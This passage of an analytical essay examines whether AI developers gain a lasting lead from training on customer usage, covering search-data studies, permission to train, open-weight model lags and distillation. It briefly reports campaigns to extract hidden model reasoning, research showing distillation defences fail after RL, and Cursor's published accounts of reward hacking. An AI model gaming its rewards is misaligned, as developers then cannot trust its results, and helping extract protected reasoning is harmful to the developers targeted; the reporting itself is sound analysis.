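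Real customers' tasks may differ less than these examples. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's data from November 2025, Claude's success rate, by its own assessment, fell only from 70% on simpler tasks to 66% on college-level ones. According to the formula, the college-level work would teach only about 7% more. That estimate is uncertain because *p* is the success rate on repeated attempts at one task, while these figures are averages over many tasks. If Claude always succeeded at two-thirds of the tasks and always failed at the rest, practising any of them again would teach it nothing.

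### Corrections and long tasks

A model can learn from corrections even on tasks where it never succeeds. RL has no good attempt to reinforce on those tasks, but a programmer who fixes the model's code provides a working solution. On the harder bug, the rival fails 95 times out of 100 and the leader fails 60 times, so the rival could get over 50% more corrections from the same work. Weaker models may also gain more from each correction, as the small model did from users' criticism in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment.

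This would help a rival catch up only if customers gave the rival difficult work and stayed to correct the results. Someone who expects a model to fail 95% of the time will probably use a different one. The company that could gain most from these corrections is therefore the least likely to receive them, which is a better reason to think task sorting matters than *p*(1 − *p*).

Harder tasks also tend to take longer, so even if their feedback is clearer, it may come too late for a fast training cycle. If a task takes a day, Cursor's five-hour cycle may have produced four newer versions of Composer before the customer responds. The feedback is then off-policy, meaning it comes from an older version of the model than the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor could wait for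 the results before updating the model, but each update would then take days.

Customers also give less feedback when they hand over a whole job. According to Anthropic's June report, producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds with Claude in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Since people use Opus much more in Claude Code, Anthropic's best model may do a lot of valuable work that gets very little feedback from users. Automatic tests can replace some of the missing feedback in programming, but they are less useful for judging whether an article is good.

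Valuable work can bring more feedback. In chat and Cowork, conversations about the tasks of high-wage occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those about the tasks of low-wage occupations. The amount of feedback seems to depend heavily on how much of the job people delegate, as well as on how difficult it is.

### Permission to train on the work

A company may also have promised not to train on its customers' most instructive sessions. Anthropic had generally not trained on consumers' chats, but in August 2025 it asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats and Claude Code sessions. If they agreed, Anthropic could keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. The change didn't apply to its business plans or the API.

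OpenAI and Google already trained on consumers' conversations unless people opted out. Like Anthropic, they told business customers they wouldn't train on their data by default. Google could use data from the free version of its API to improve its products, but not data from the paid version.

Much of the evidence that better models get harder work therefore comes from customers whose work model developers usually can't train on. OpenRouter sells API access, although the companies that host models there have varying data policies. Anthropic's business terms also cover its API customers, who match the model to the value of the task more closely than its chat users do. The makers of coding tools may be better placed to learn from this work than the companies whose models they use, because they have their own agreements with customers and can see what happens to the code afterwards.

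Anthropic can still train on some of the difficult work. The consumer terms cover programmers who use Claude Code through a Pro or Max plan, so Anthropic can train on their sessions if they agree. The 54% figure for Opus doesn't separate these sessions from those of business customers, so it doesn't show how much of the difficult work Anthropic is allowed to train on.

Consumer chats, meanwhile, have become less demanding. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude.ai, and the average wage for users' tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Anthropic attributes the changes partly to new, more casual users and partly to coding work moving from the chat app to the API and Claude Code. A company that grows by attracting casual users gets more data it may train on, but perhaps little additional difficult work.

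Companies can still learn something from sessions they can't train on. In its reports, Anthropic classifies API conversations as well as consumer ones, without revealing what individual customers wrote. An AI company could use these statistics to decide which tasks to build for its own training, as Cursor did when it matched its simulated tasks to the most common uses of its product.

AI companies could also pay for permission to train, and Patel expects them to offer discounts. OpenRouter already does this on a tiny scale, giving application developers 1% off if they let it count their use in its public rankings, according to Demirer and colleagues. Permission to train on a company's private code would presumably cost much more, especially if the code contains solutions that its competitors haven't found.

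## How much the next user's data adds

Permission to train on a customer's work is worth little if the model has already learned the same things from earlier customers. Economists have tested this most thoroughly in web search, where a search engine records which results people click and uses those clicks to rank results for all users' later searches.

### Popular and rare searches

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) studied whether Google gives better results because of its algorithm or because of its data. They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz kept its algorithm and its index of web pages fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of data on past clicks, from everything it had down to 0.1% of it. More than 500 people then rated results for 493 of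 these queries from Cliqz, Google and Microsoft's Bing on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced each result.

Cliqz grouped the queries by how often its users had searched for them during one week:

| Queries by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
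| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

In the three most popular groups of queries, Cliqz's results improved until it was using about 20% of its data, and hardly at all after that. By then they were about as good as Google's. In the two rarest groups, which made up 74% of the traffic, Cliqz's results were much worse than Google's, but they were still improving when it used all its data. They also overlapped more with Google's as Cliqz used more data. So the gap was in rare queries, and more data narrowed it. The experiment doesn't show whether enough data would have closed it.

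The way Cliqz reduced its data may exaggerate the effect on rare queries. Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each link by the chosen percentage and rounded down, so a link with a single click lost it even at the 90% level. Randomly deleting a tenth of the data would usually have kept that click. Klein and colleagues, though, think their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because a search engine with less data would also have a worse-trained algorithm.

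### What people do about better results

Rare queries are less of a problem for a larger search engine. A query that Cliqz's users typed once a week might reach Google thousands of times. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that 38.7% of searches in a year of Bing's records were for queries searched fewer than 100 times.

To measure what Bing learns from each search, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of from the previous year. They measured quality by the click rate, the share of searches in which someone clicked the top result. People who search for a news event early may click more than people who search later, so they used only the changes in the click rate that came from Bing putting a different result at the top.

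The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches, as the small model of the loop assumed. Under the paper's formula, each doubling of past searches adds about half a percentage point. The paper estimates that Bing's average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data.

They also ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those chose to stay with Bing afterwards. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

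For some of the people who accepted, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These users rated Bing lower, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true drop could be anywhere from zero to nine points. According to the researchers' summary of an earlier version for ProMarket, a site about competition policy, Google users who tried this worsened Bing found it only slightly worse than they had expected Bing to be.

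Allcott and colleagues put the two sets of results into a model of the market. In that model, Google's market share would stay at 88.9% if it gave Bing its click data. Even if all users paid attention and knew how good both search engines were, sharing the data would shift less than half a percentage point of the market. Feedback from data strengthened the effect of other changes, such as a new default search engine, by only about 1%. In the small model, that corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.01. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative because it applies what they learned from new queries to all other queries.

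Both studies can be right, because Klein and colleagues measured the quality of results for rare queries, while Allcott and colleagues also measured what users do when quality changes. A search engine can get much better at rare queries without attracting many people, especially if Google's users never try it. Bing also started with far more data than Cliqz, so it had less to gain from adding more.

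The studies do conflict on whether moderate differences in quality could produce huge differences in market share. Klein and colleagues suggest they could, because search engines are free and people have little reason to use any but the best. The experiment with reversed results is evidence against this.

Search users respond weakly to differences in quality, and people who open the same chatbot out of habit probably do too. Developers on OpenRouter respond strongly, so the same improvement from data would raise a coding model's market share much more than Bing's.

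### Learning without the leader's data

A third experiment shows how a smaller company's own data can make up for losing access to a leader's. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) worked with a Chinese technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. The company paid a leading search engine for some of these suggestions and mixed them with its own. For 108 days in 2021, it removed the leader's suggestions for a random half of 2.39 million users.

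These users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the others. The gap was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% by the end. It also narrowed among new users, so people were probably not just getting used to worse suggestions. The gap was smaller, too, for queries that the same user or others had searched for before. Lei and colleagues conclude that the company's own suggestions improved as it collected more data on them, and that relying on the leader had slowed this improvement.

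The company therefore made up about half of its initial loss in 16 weeks. It had well over a million users in that half of the experiment, which a very small competitor would not have. Lei and colleagues also cannot separate the value of the leader's data from that of its algorithm, because the company received only finished suggestions.

With worse suggestions, people made about the same number of searches, but they pressed the search button 5.7% more often instead of clicking on a suggestion. As in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, a change in quality had little effect on how much people used the product.

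Earlier studies also found positive but diminishing returns to data. In 2017, He and colleagues compared records from two large search engines and found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches for a query raised the click rate by about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 under Allcott and colleagues' formula. In 2023, Schaefer and Sapi found that the click rate at Yahoo rose by 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, where the formula gives 6.1. They also found that a search engine learned faster when it had information about individual users. In a 2019 study of Amazon, Bajari and colleagues found that longer records improved forecasts, but by less and less. Google had used the idea of diminishing returns to argue that its scale mattered little. Most of this work was observational. He and colleagues followed each query over time to account for some queries being easier than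 others, but that doesn't rule out changes in who was searching for it.

### Whether work has a long tail

Large search engines have an advantage on rare queries because search engines learn little about one query from another. Cliqz's algorithm used clicks on similar queries, but its results for rare queries were still poor. When Allcott and colleagues allowed for learning across queries at Bing, their estimates barely changed.

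Some work tasks are also rare, like the one-off questions that Casado and Lauten's support chatbot couldn't answer. A language model can handle many of these tasks without any data on them. Usage data helps most when a task depends on something the model couldn't have worked out, such as how a bank's thirty-year-old payment system records refunds.

That kind of lesson may help very few other customers. If a lesson applies widely, a smaller rival will probably learn it too, from its own customers. The leader's advantage therefore has to come from many lessons that each matter to a few people. This is how Google's advantage on rare queries works, and a coding assistant with ten million users could have a similar advantage with obscure software libraries and unusual combinations of tools.

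Customers may be slow to notice such an advantage. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is a theoretical study of how people learn from experience which tasks they can trust an AI model with. It assumes that each experience informs them only about similar tasks. If an update improves the model at a task unlike any they have tried, they won't notice until they try that task, and they may never try it. Suppose a programmer once watched an assistant ruin a database and now uses it only for web pages. An assistant that is better with databases won't win this programmer over, and it won't get to learn from their database work.

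### Whether lessons carry over

Whether one company can lead in every kind of work depends partly on how well lessons from one kind of work carry over to others. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vela*, studied a similar question using the activity of 100,000 people on a social media platform. They showed a language model the first two-thirds of a stretch of someone's activity and asked questions about the rest, such as what the person would buy. They also asked it to explain what people did and to summarise their interests.

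Training on 4,700 examples raised the model's score on such questions from 51.5 to 59.2. Training on 75,000, sixteen times as many, raised it only to 63.0, so each doubling of the data after the first 4,700 examples added about one point. Across all ten tests, the model did best with 18,800 examples, so the other three-quarters of the data brought no overall gain.

Training on all 75,000 also raised the average on five general tests, including mathematics, science and following instructions, by 4 points. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that data on users' behaviour improves a model's general abilities. But a much larger model had written the answers in the training examples. When the smaller model was trained on its own best answers instead, its average on the general tests didn't change. That run used only 9,375 examples, but half as many examples with the larger model's answers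 had raised the average by 1.6 points. Most of the general improvement therefore probably came from distillation, and a company with no users in this field could get it by training on a stronger model's answers.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives better evidence that feedback itself can improve a model beyond the conversations it came from. Its method compares a model's original answer with how the same model would have answered if it had seen the user's next message, then trains it toward the second, without using a stronger model. Training on real conversations from WildChat improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following, without making the model worse at other tasks.

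Following instructions is useful in almost any job, so we would expect that skill to transfer, but specialised skills may not. When Kongsilp trained a customer-service model mostly on successful airline cases, the model got much worse at telephone support.

### How quickly usage data goes stale

A leader's past use matters less if old data soon loses its value, as seems to happen in web search. Lei and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chiou and Tucker, which found that users' click rates didn't change when Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept data on individuals to 90 days.

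Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, found something similar at Alipay, a Chinese payment service. They trained models to summarise people's behaviour, mainly from payment records, and tested whether the summaries helped with tasks such as marketing and assessing risk. Extending each person's history from 30 to 60 days clearly helped, but extending it from 60 to 120 days added little. They attribute this to repetition in people's behaviour. For example, if someone buys the same train ticket every morning, another two months of records add little new information.

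Usage data for language models loses value as the model changes, as well as when the world does. A complaint about a mistake that the current model no longer makes is of little use for training it. Tasks stay useful for longer. A company that has saved a difficult bug, along with tests for checking a fix, can give it to every new model until one fixes it reliably. Conversations can also stay useful after the model that took part in them is gone. Peng and colleagues, for example, used old ones to build a reward model for training newer models. How quickly a leader's data loses value therefore depends partly on what the leader chose to record.

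Rapid growth also makes old data less important. If use doubles every six months, half the data a company has ever collected is less than six months old. A newcomer that matched the leader's use for those six months would have half as much data as the leader. With logarithmic returns, it would be only one doubling behind.

### More users and more copies

Patel guessed that progress would follow a power law in the number of deployed copies. *LUMOS* (2025) reports a power law for the amount of data used to train a model that predicts users' behaviour. The model's error (its "loss") is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.048, so ten times as much data reduces it by about 10%. Doubling the size of the model reduces it by about as much, so in this case a rival with a tenth of the data could have caught up by using a model twice as large, though these models were tiny compared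 with chatbots.

At Alipay, Dou and colleagues increased the number of users in their data from 10 million to 100 million, and most of the improvement came before 30 million. This levelling off depended partly on their method. When they compressed each person's history into a short series of codes before training, the results kept improving past the point where training on the raw records had stalled. Compression began to show an advantage at around 12 million users, and the advantage grew as users were added. A company that seems to have more data than it can use may therefore need only a better method, which would help it more than it would help a rival with a few million users.

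There is less evidence for language models that learn from work. Echo's scores were still rising at 200,000 samples, and Peng and colleagues got better reward models from more people. Neither result measures how much faster a deployed model improves when more people use it, and no published experiment seems to.

Robotics researchers have come closer, since they can count the machines. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a "data flywheel" in which a fleet of robots pools its experience to improve the model that controls them all. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measured the effect of fleet size, using up to 96 robots that each collected data for the same amount of time. People first taught the shared model through demonstrations and corrections. It then learned by imitating the robots' successful attempts, with extra practice on moments that resembled those just before a failure.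 People still reset the equipment and recorded whether each attempt had worked.

Larger fleets generally did better. In packing a phone, a job with several stages, the model failed 25 of 120 attempts before the fleet began learning, but only twice after learning from 96 robots. The test used two robots that had contributed no data, so the improvement carried over to new machines, as learning across users requires. But a smaller fleet might reach the same level with more time.

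*ENPIRE* (2026) measured how much time a larger fleet saves when AI coding agents, one per robot, try out ways of training robots. One robot took about five hours to master pushing a T-shaped block into position, while eight took about two. The eight robots therefore learned only two and a half times as fast and used about 16 hours of robot time instead of five. For inserting a pin, the larger fleet cut the time from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The single robot eventually reached the same standard in both tasks.

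## How rivals catch up without having the users

In the robot experiments, a single robot eventually learned what the fleet had. An AI company with few users can also catch up slowly by learning from the users it has, or it can get the same skills elsewhere. The more it gets elsewhere, the larger the leakage. In the small model of the loop, leakage can turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

### Learning from the leader's answers

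Distillation is the most direct way to catch up. If a coding assistant has learned from thousands of corrections to avoid an outdated command, a rival that trains its own model on the assistant's answers will pick up the habit without seeing the corrections.

A model trained on another model's answers learns more when those answers include the reasoning behind them. OpenAI hides its models' written reasoning from customers, partly so that rivals can't train on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract this reasoning that had begun by early July 2026. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), but it offered no hard evidence for the link, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*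 (Johnson, 2026).

A rival may not need the leading model's exact reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a defence right after the student model finishes copying, whereas a real competitor would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning (RL). Some defences looked effective before RL but failed after it. Training on rough material that anyone can get through current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as training on the full hidden text recovered by more sophisticated attacks. This fits how RL works, since even a poor copy of the leader's method can help if it produces the first few successes.

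OpenAI's tests seem to conflict with this result. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that student models trained on exact reasoning beat those trained on high-level summaries, even after some RL. Both results could be right, because a summary may leave out too much for a student to reconstruct the steps, and OpenAI used only a small amount of RL.

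Distillation is also limited by the questions the rival thinks to ask, and this limit matters more for usage feedback. The rival can easily ask the leader's model for common bug fixes, but it probably won't ask how an obscure library fails on an old operating system unless its own users have run into the problem. If a leader's advantage consists mostly of many rare lessons, as in web search, distillation will pass on the common lessons but miss much of that advantage.

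### People and published methods

Researchers also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. In his interview with Nadella, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic had hired an entire reasoning team from Google in 2024, that Meta had more recently hired another large group from Google, and that Meta had spent over $20 billion on talent. Someone who makes such a move knows how to turn users' edits and retries into rewards, and which ways of doing this have failed. They can't legally take that data with them, so they are most useful to a company that already has users but doesn't know how to learn from them.

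Rivals can get the same kind of knowledge for free from publications. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it followed a published paper and removed a part of GRPO that biased the length of the model's answers. It also updated the model's weights while attempts were still under way, much as another published system does. Cursor then published its own recipe. Competitors who read its accounts of reward hacking could avoid repeating the same mistakes on their own customers.

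### Buying and manufacturing practice

A company without users can buy substitutes for their feedback. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 35 companies sell practice environments, which are copies of websites or office software where a model can attempt tasks and earn rewards. A copy of one website often costs about $20,000, and the buyer can reuse it for every later model. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, 500 would cost $10 million, a small part of the cost of developing a leading model.

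Other firms supply doctors, lawyers and bankers who design tasks from their own work, write sample solutions and grade a model's attempts. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest of these firms, sells to Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Z.AI as well as to American companies. They also think that bought environments did a lot to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.AI's GLM-4.6, but they don't give a measurement. Many vendors sell their environments under exclusive contracts, so a follower can't buy everything the leader has.

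AI developers can create programming tasks without hiring anyone. The SWE-rebench project started with about 450,000 proposed changes to public code and, without human labour, turned 21,336 of them into problems with automatic tests. SWE-smith uses a model to plant bugs in working software and keeps the bugs that make a test fail. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

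These methods are better at replacing users' tasks than users' judgments. A planted bug comes with a test for the fix, but it doesn't come with a vague request from a programmer who isn't sure what is wrong. Simulated users can supply some of that vagueness, though Cursor finds people hard to simulate. Reed's objection also applies, because an expert can write a plausible sales pitch for practice but can't supply a real customer's decision.

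A company can also learn from people who use its other products but have never opened its chatbot. Kourabi and Patel note that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people work in its documents and spreadsheets, and they think only time and internal politics are keeping it from training Gemini on this behaviour. Google has also made products such as Gmail harder to scrape, which hinders rivals who want to build copies for their models to practise on.

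### What the lag of open-weight models measures

Open-weight models give followers a much better starting point. A company that downloads one gets everything its developer trained into it, including anything the developer learned from users or copied from a leader. How much this helps a follower catch up depends on how far the open model is behind the leader's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

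The lag varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the research group's estimates, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in cybersecurity in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Skill and date | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | About 4 months |
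| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | About 3 months |
| Cybersecurity, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

(Epoch AI published its October figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.)

If a lag stays at three months, the follower is improving as fast as the leader. If the leader were pulling away, the lag would grow, because the follower would need more than a month to match each month of the leader's progress. That trend doesn't appear in the table or in the lags Raschka calculated for the release dates of major open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64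 days behind.

The gap in ability between two models can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. If all models improved twice as fast, a follower three months behind would be twice as far behind in ability. On Epoch AI's index, the gap grew only slightly, from about 7 points in 2025, when the lag was three months, to 8 points in 2026, when it was four.

The true lag is probably longer than three months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally, so private tests are a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work. Results for older models also depend on the choice of tests. Llama 3.1 405B looks 71 days behind on Raschka's index, but on the tests that SemiAnalysis used, no open model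 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until December of that year. Raschka also acknowledges that closed developers may have had better models that they hadn't released.

Even if we measured followers' lag behind the leader perfectly, we couldn't infer from it how much leaders learn from use. The lag would stay constant if usage feedback were weak, or if it were strong but followers copied the results a few months later. In the second case, the leader's users would be speeding up the whole industry.

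### Composer and the winner's curse

Cursor used an open-weight model to compete with its own suppliers. It had sold access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic through its code editor long before it built its own. Cursor based Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It chose Kimi partly for its programming knowledge and how well it predicted Cursor's own code.

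Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, 61.7% on Terminal-Bench (a public test of command-line work) and 73.7% on a multilingual test of software repair. Cursor considered these scores comparable to those of the best models of the time. Cursor also found that RL raised the share of problems that Composer solved at least once in several attempts, whereas some researchers suspect that RL only makes a model more consistent at things it could already sometimes do. The open model Composer started from therefore didn't set a fixed limit on what it could learn.

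The next version came closer to the leaders. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, gives these scores:

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index, rivals at very high or maximum effort | 63 | 67 | 65 |
| CursorBench, rivals at highest effort | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench, rivals at default effort | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |

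The independent Coding Agent Index is a more convincing comparison than CursorBench, which Cursor designed itself. Composer came third on the index, but it cost an average of $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus at maximum effort. For most programming work, many customers would accept a slightly worse model at about a ninth of the price.

This resembles the winner's curse Nadella described in his interview with Patel, where he mentioned Cursor as a company likely to build its own model. Moonshot had paid to develop Kimi K2.5, but the feedback from Composer's users went to Cursor. The makers of the closed models also lost whatever they might have learned from the work Cursor moved to Composer.

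How much users' feedback contributed to Composer's scores is less clear. The Batch lists two main changes between Composer 2 and 2.5. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, such as removing a feature from an application without breaking the rest, and it gave the model written hints during RL after errors such as a wrong tool call. A competitor could do both without any users. However, Kourabi and Patel say carefully selected user data enabled Cursor and its rival Windsurf to train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Cursor also knew from its product which tasks to imitate. The case shows that the owner of a product can get near the frontier in one field and that it then keeps the feedback, but it doesn't show that feedback was the main reason for Composer's scores.

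Dylan Patel objected to the winner's curse itself. He told Nadella that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from well below 40% to over 60% during 2025, even though there were more Chinese open-weight models than ever. If models were becoming a commodity, margins should have fallen. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation, which would leave closed models with more varied and demanding work. Another Interconnects article's explanation is that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

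Cursor didn't stay independent for long. In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, obtained the right to buy it for $60 billion. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first Grok model trained with Cursor. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, and Cursor (2026) said it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. The price suggests that SpaceX valued Cursor's users and what it could learn from them, although it was also buying a workforce and a fast-growing business. Cursor evidently thought it needed more computing power than it could get alone. One company now owns the product, its feedback and a leading model maker's chips, which is closer to the loop Patel feared than to the one Nadella described.

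### How leaders can slow the followers

The leaders can try to close these channels. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Overall leakage may not have fallen by as much, because Javaheri and colleagues found that a rival can do well with only an approximation of the reasoning.

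The defences show signs of working. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation.

Moonshot's recent progress is evidence that a rival can catch up without distilling a leader's model. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on a widely used index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's and Google's best models at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls this the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because the American companies had already strengthened their defences against it.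 Moonshot has credited its gains to original work on model architecture. Whether or not Moonshot used distillation, the timing doesn't rule it out, because a company could have collected a leading model's outputs over the summer and still used them in October.

American chip rules may also slow the same companies. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences aimed at keeping Chinese companies from using large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and the campaign against distillation as a joint threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. The Business Times' sources say GLM-5.5 could be delayed until early 2027 or later, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses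 all its overseas computing power.

Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as good as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and it has fallen another day behind every day since. With six months between releases, a model that starts two months behind is eight months behind when its successor arrives, and five months behind on average. With a year between releases, it is fourteen months behind when its successor arrives, and eight on average. Other open-weight developers could fill the gap, and those outside China, such as Amazon, don't face the same limits. Z.AI has found a partial way around those limits. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models about three or four times as large.

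A shortage of chips would also widen the lag, so if it does widen in 2027, that won't necessarily be because the leaders have more users.

A leading company that hides too much of its model's reasoning, or blocks too many suspicious accounts, may lose customers and the feedback they would have provided. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

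### Building the next model with the leader's last one

Some people think a follower can gain even from AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader uses each version of its model to help build the next, and has reached version 8. A follower could rent version 8 to help build its own version 9, without having paid to develop versions 6 and 7. It would be using the model as a programmer and research assistant rather than copying its answers, so the limits of distillation wouldn't apply. This use is also hard to distinguish from what ordinary customers do.

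The weakness of relying on the leader's models is the delay before their release. If the leader uses version 8 internally for four months before selling access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, it has a four-month start on version 9. When a new version takes six months to build, an equally capable follower saves a lot of money but still finishes four months after the leader. If better models cut the building time to three months, the same delay would leave the follower more than a whole version behind. The follower also needs enough chips to run the experiments, and the leader can refuse to release version 8 at all.

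So a follower can probably use this method to stay close to a leader that releases its models promptly, but not to keep up with one that holds them back. A leader that holds a model back also loses the experience it would gain from that model's use, as Patel argued. It could release a weaker model and use its customers' hardest problems to train the stronger one. But the corrections it collected would mostly concern the weaker model's mistakes, and its rivals could rent that model too.

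## What the market record shows, and what else could explain it

If training on use had a loop gain well above 1, OpenAI should be far ahead by now. ChatGPT gave it the first mass audience for a language model in 2022, and its GPT-4 led most public rankings in 2023. Over the next two years, far more people used ChatGPT than Anthropic's Claude. But in November 2026, an Anthropic model had the highest score among 74 models on a leading index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

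### Use and capability since ChatGPT

AI companies count users in different ways, so revenue is a better guide to how much paid work their models do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic started far behind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on rented computing in both 2024 and 2025.

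In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared OpenAI and Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast around the second half of 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI overtook its rivals and stayed ahead for a while. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

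Anthropic began gaining on OpenAI while OpenAI still had more users, revenue and computing power. This is evidence against the simplest version of the feedback loop, in which the most-used model wins. A version based on task sorting fits better, since Anthropic received more than 60% of programming spending on OpenRouter for most of 2025. But that spending came from API customers, and Anthropic had promised not to train on their work by default.

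This table compares usage with capability. The computing figures are Epoch AI's estimates, in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents, and the scores are from Artificial Analysis's index in October and November 2026.

| Company | Use | AI computing power, end of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue growing about tenfold a year into early 2026 | Over 1 million | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | Revenue growing three- or fourfold a year | About 1.7 million | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) |
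| Google | Gemini, alongside Search, Gmail and Docs | About 4 million, slightly under half of it for its AI lab | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Meta | An assistant inside apps that billions of people use | About 2.3 million, shared with advertising and news feeds | 44 (Muse Wonder) |

The gap at the top is less certain than it looks in the table. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 also gets its score partly by working longer. It used 275 million tokens on the index's tasks, against a median of 72.8 million, and cost $26.54 per task. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found the model worthwhile only at high effort. LeMagIT also said the model put Anthropic back at the top of the rankings, which implies a rival had led at least one of them shortly before.

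Rankings also depend on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in late October, so that 60% of it now comes from tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the new ranking.

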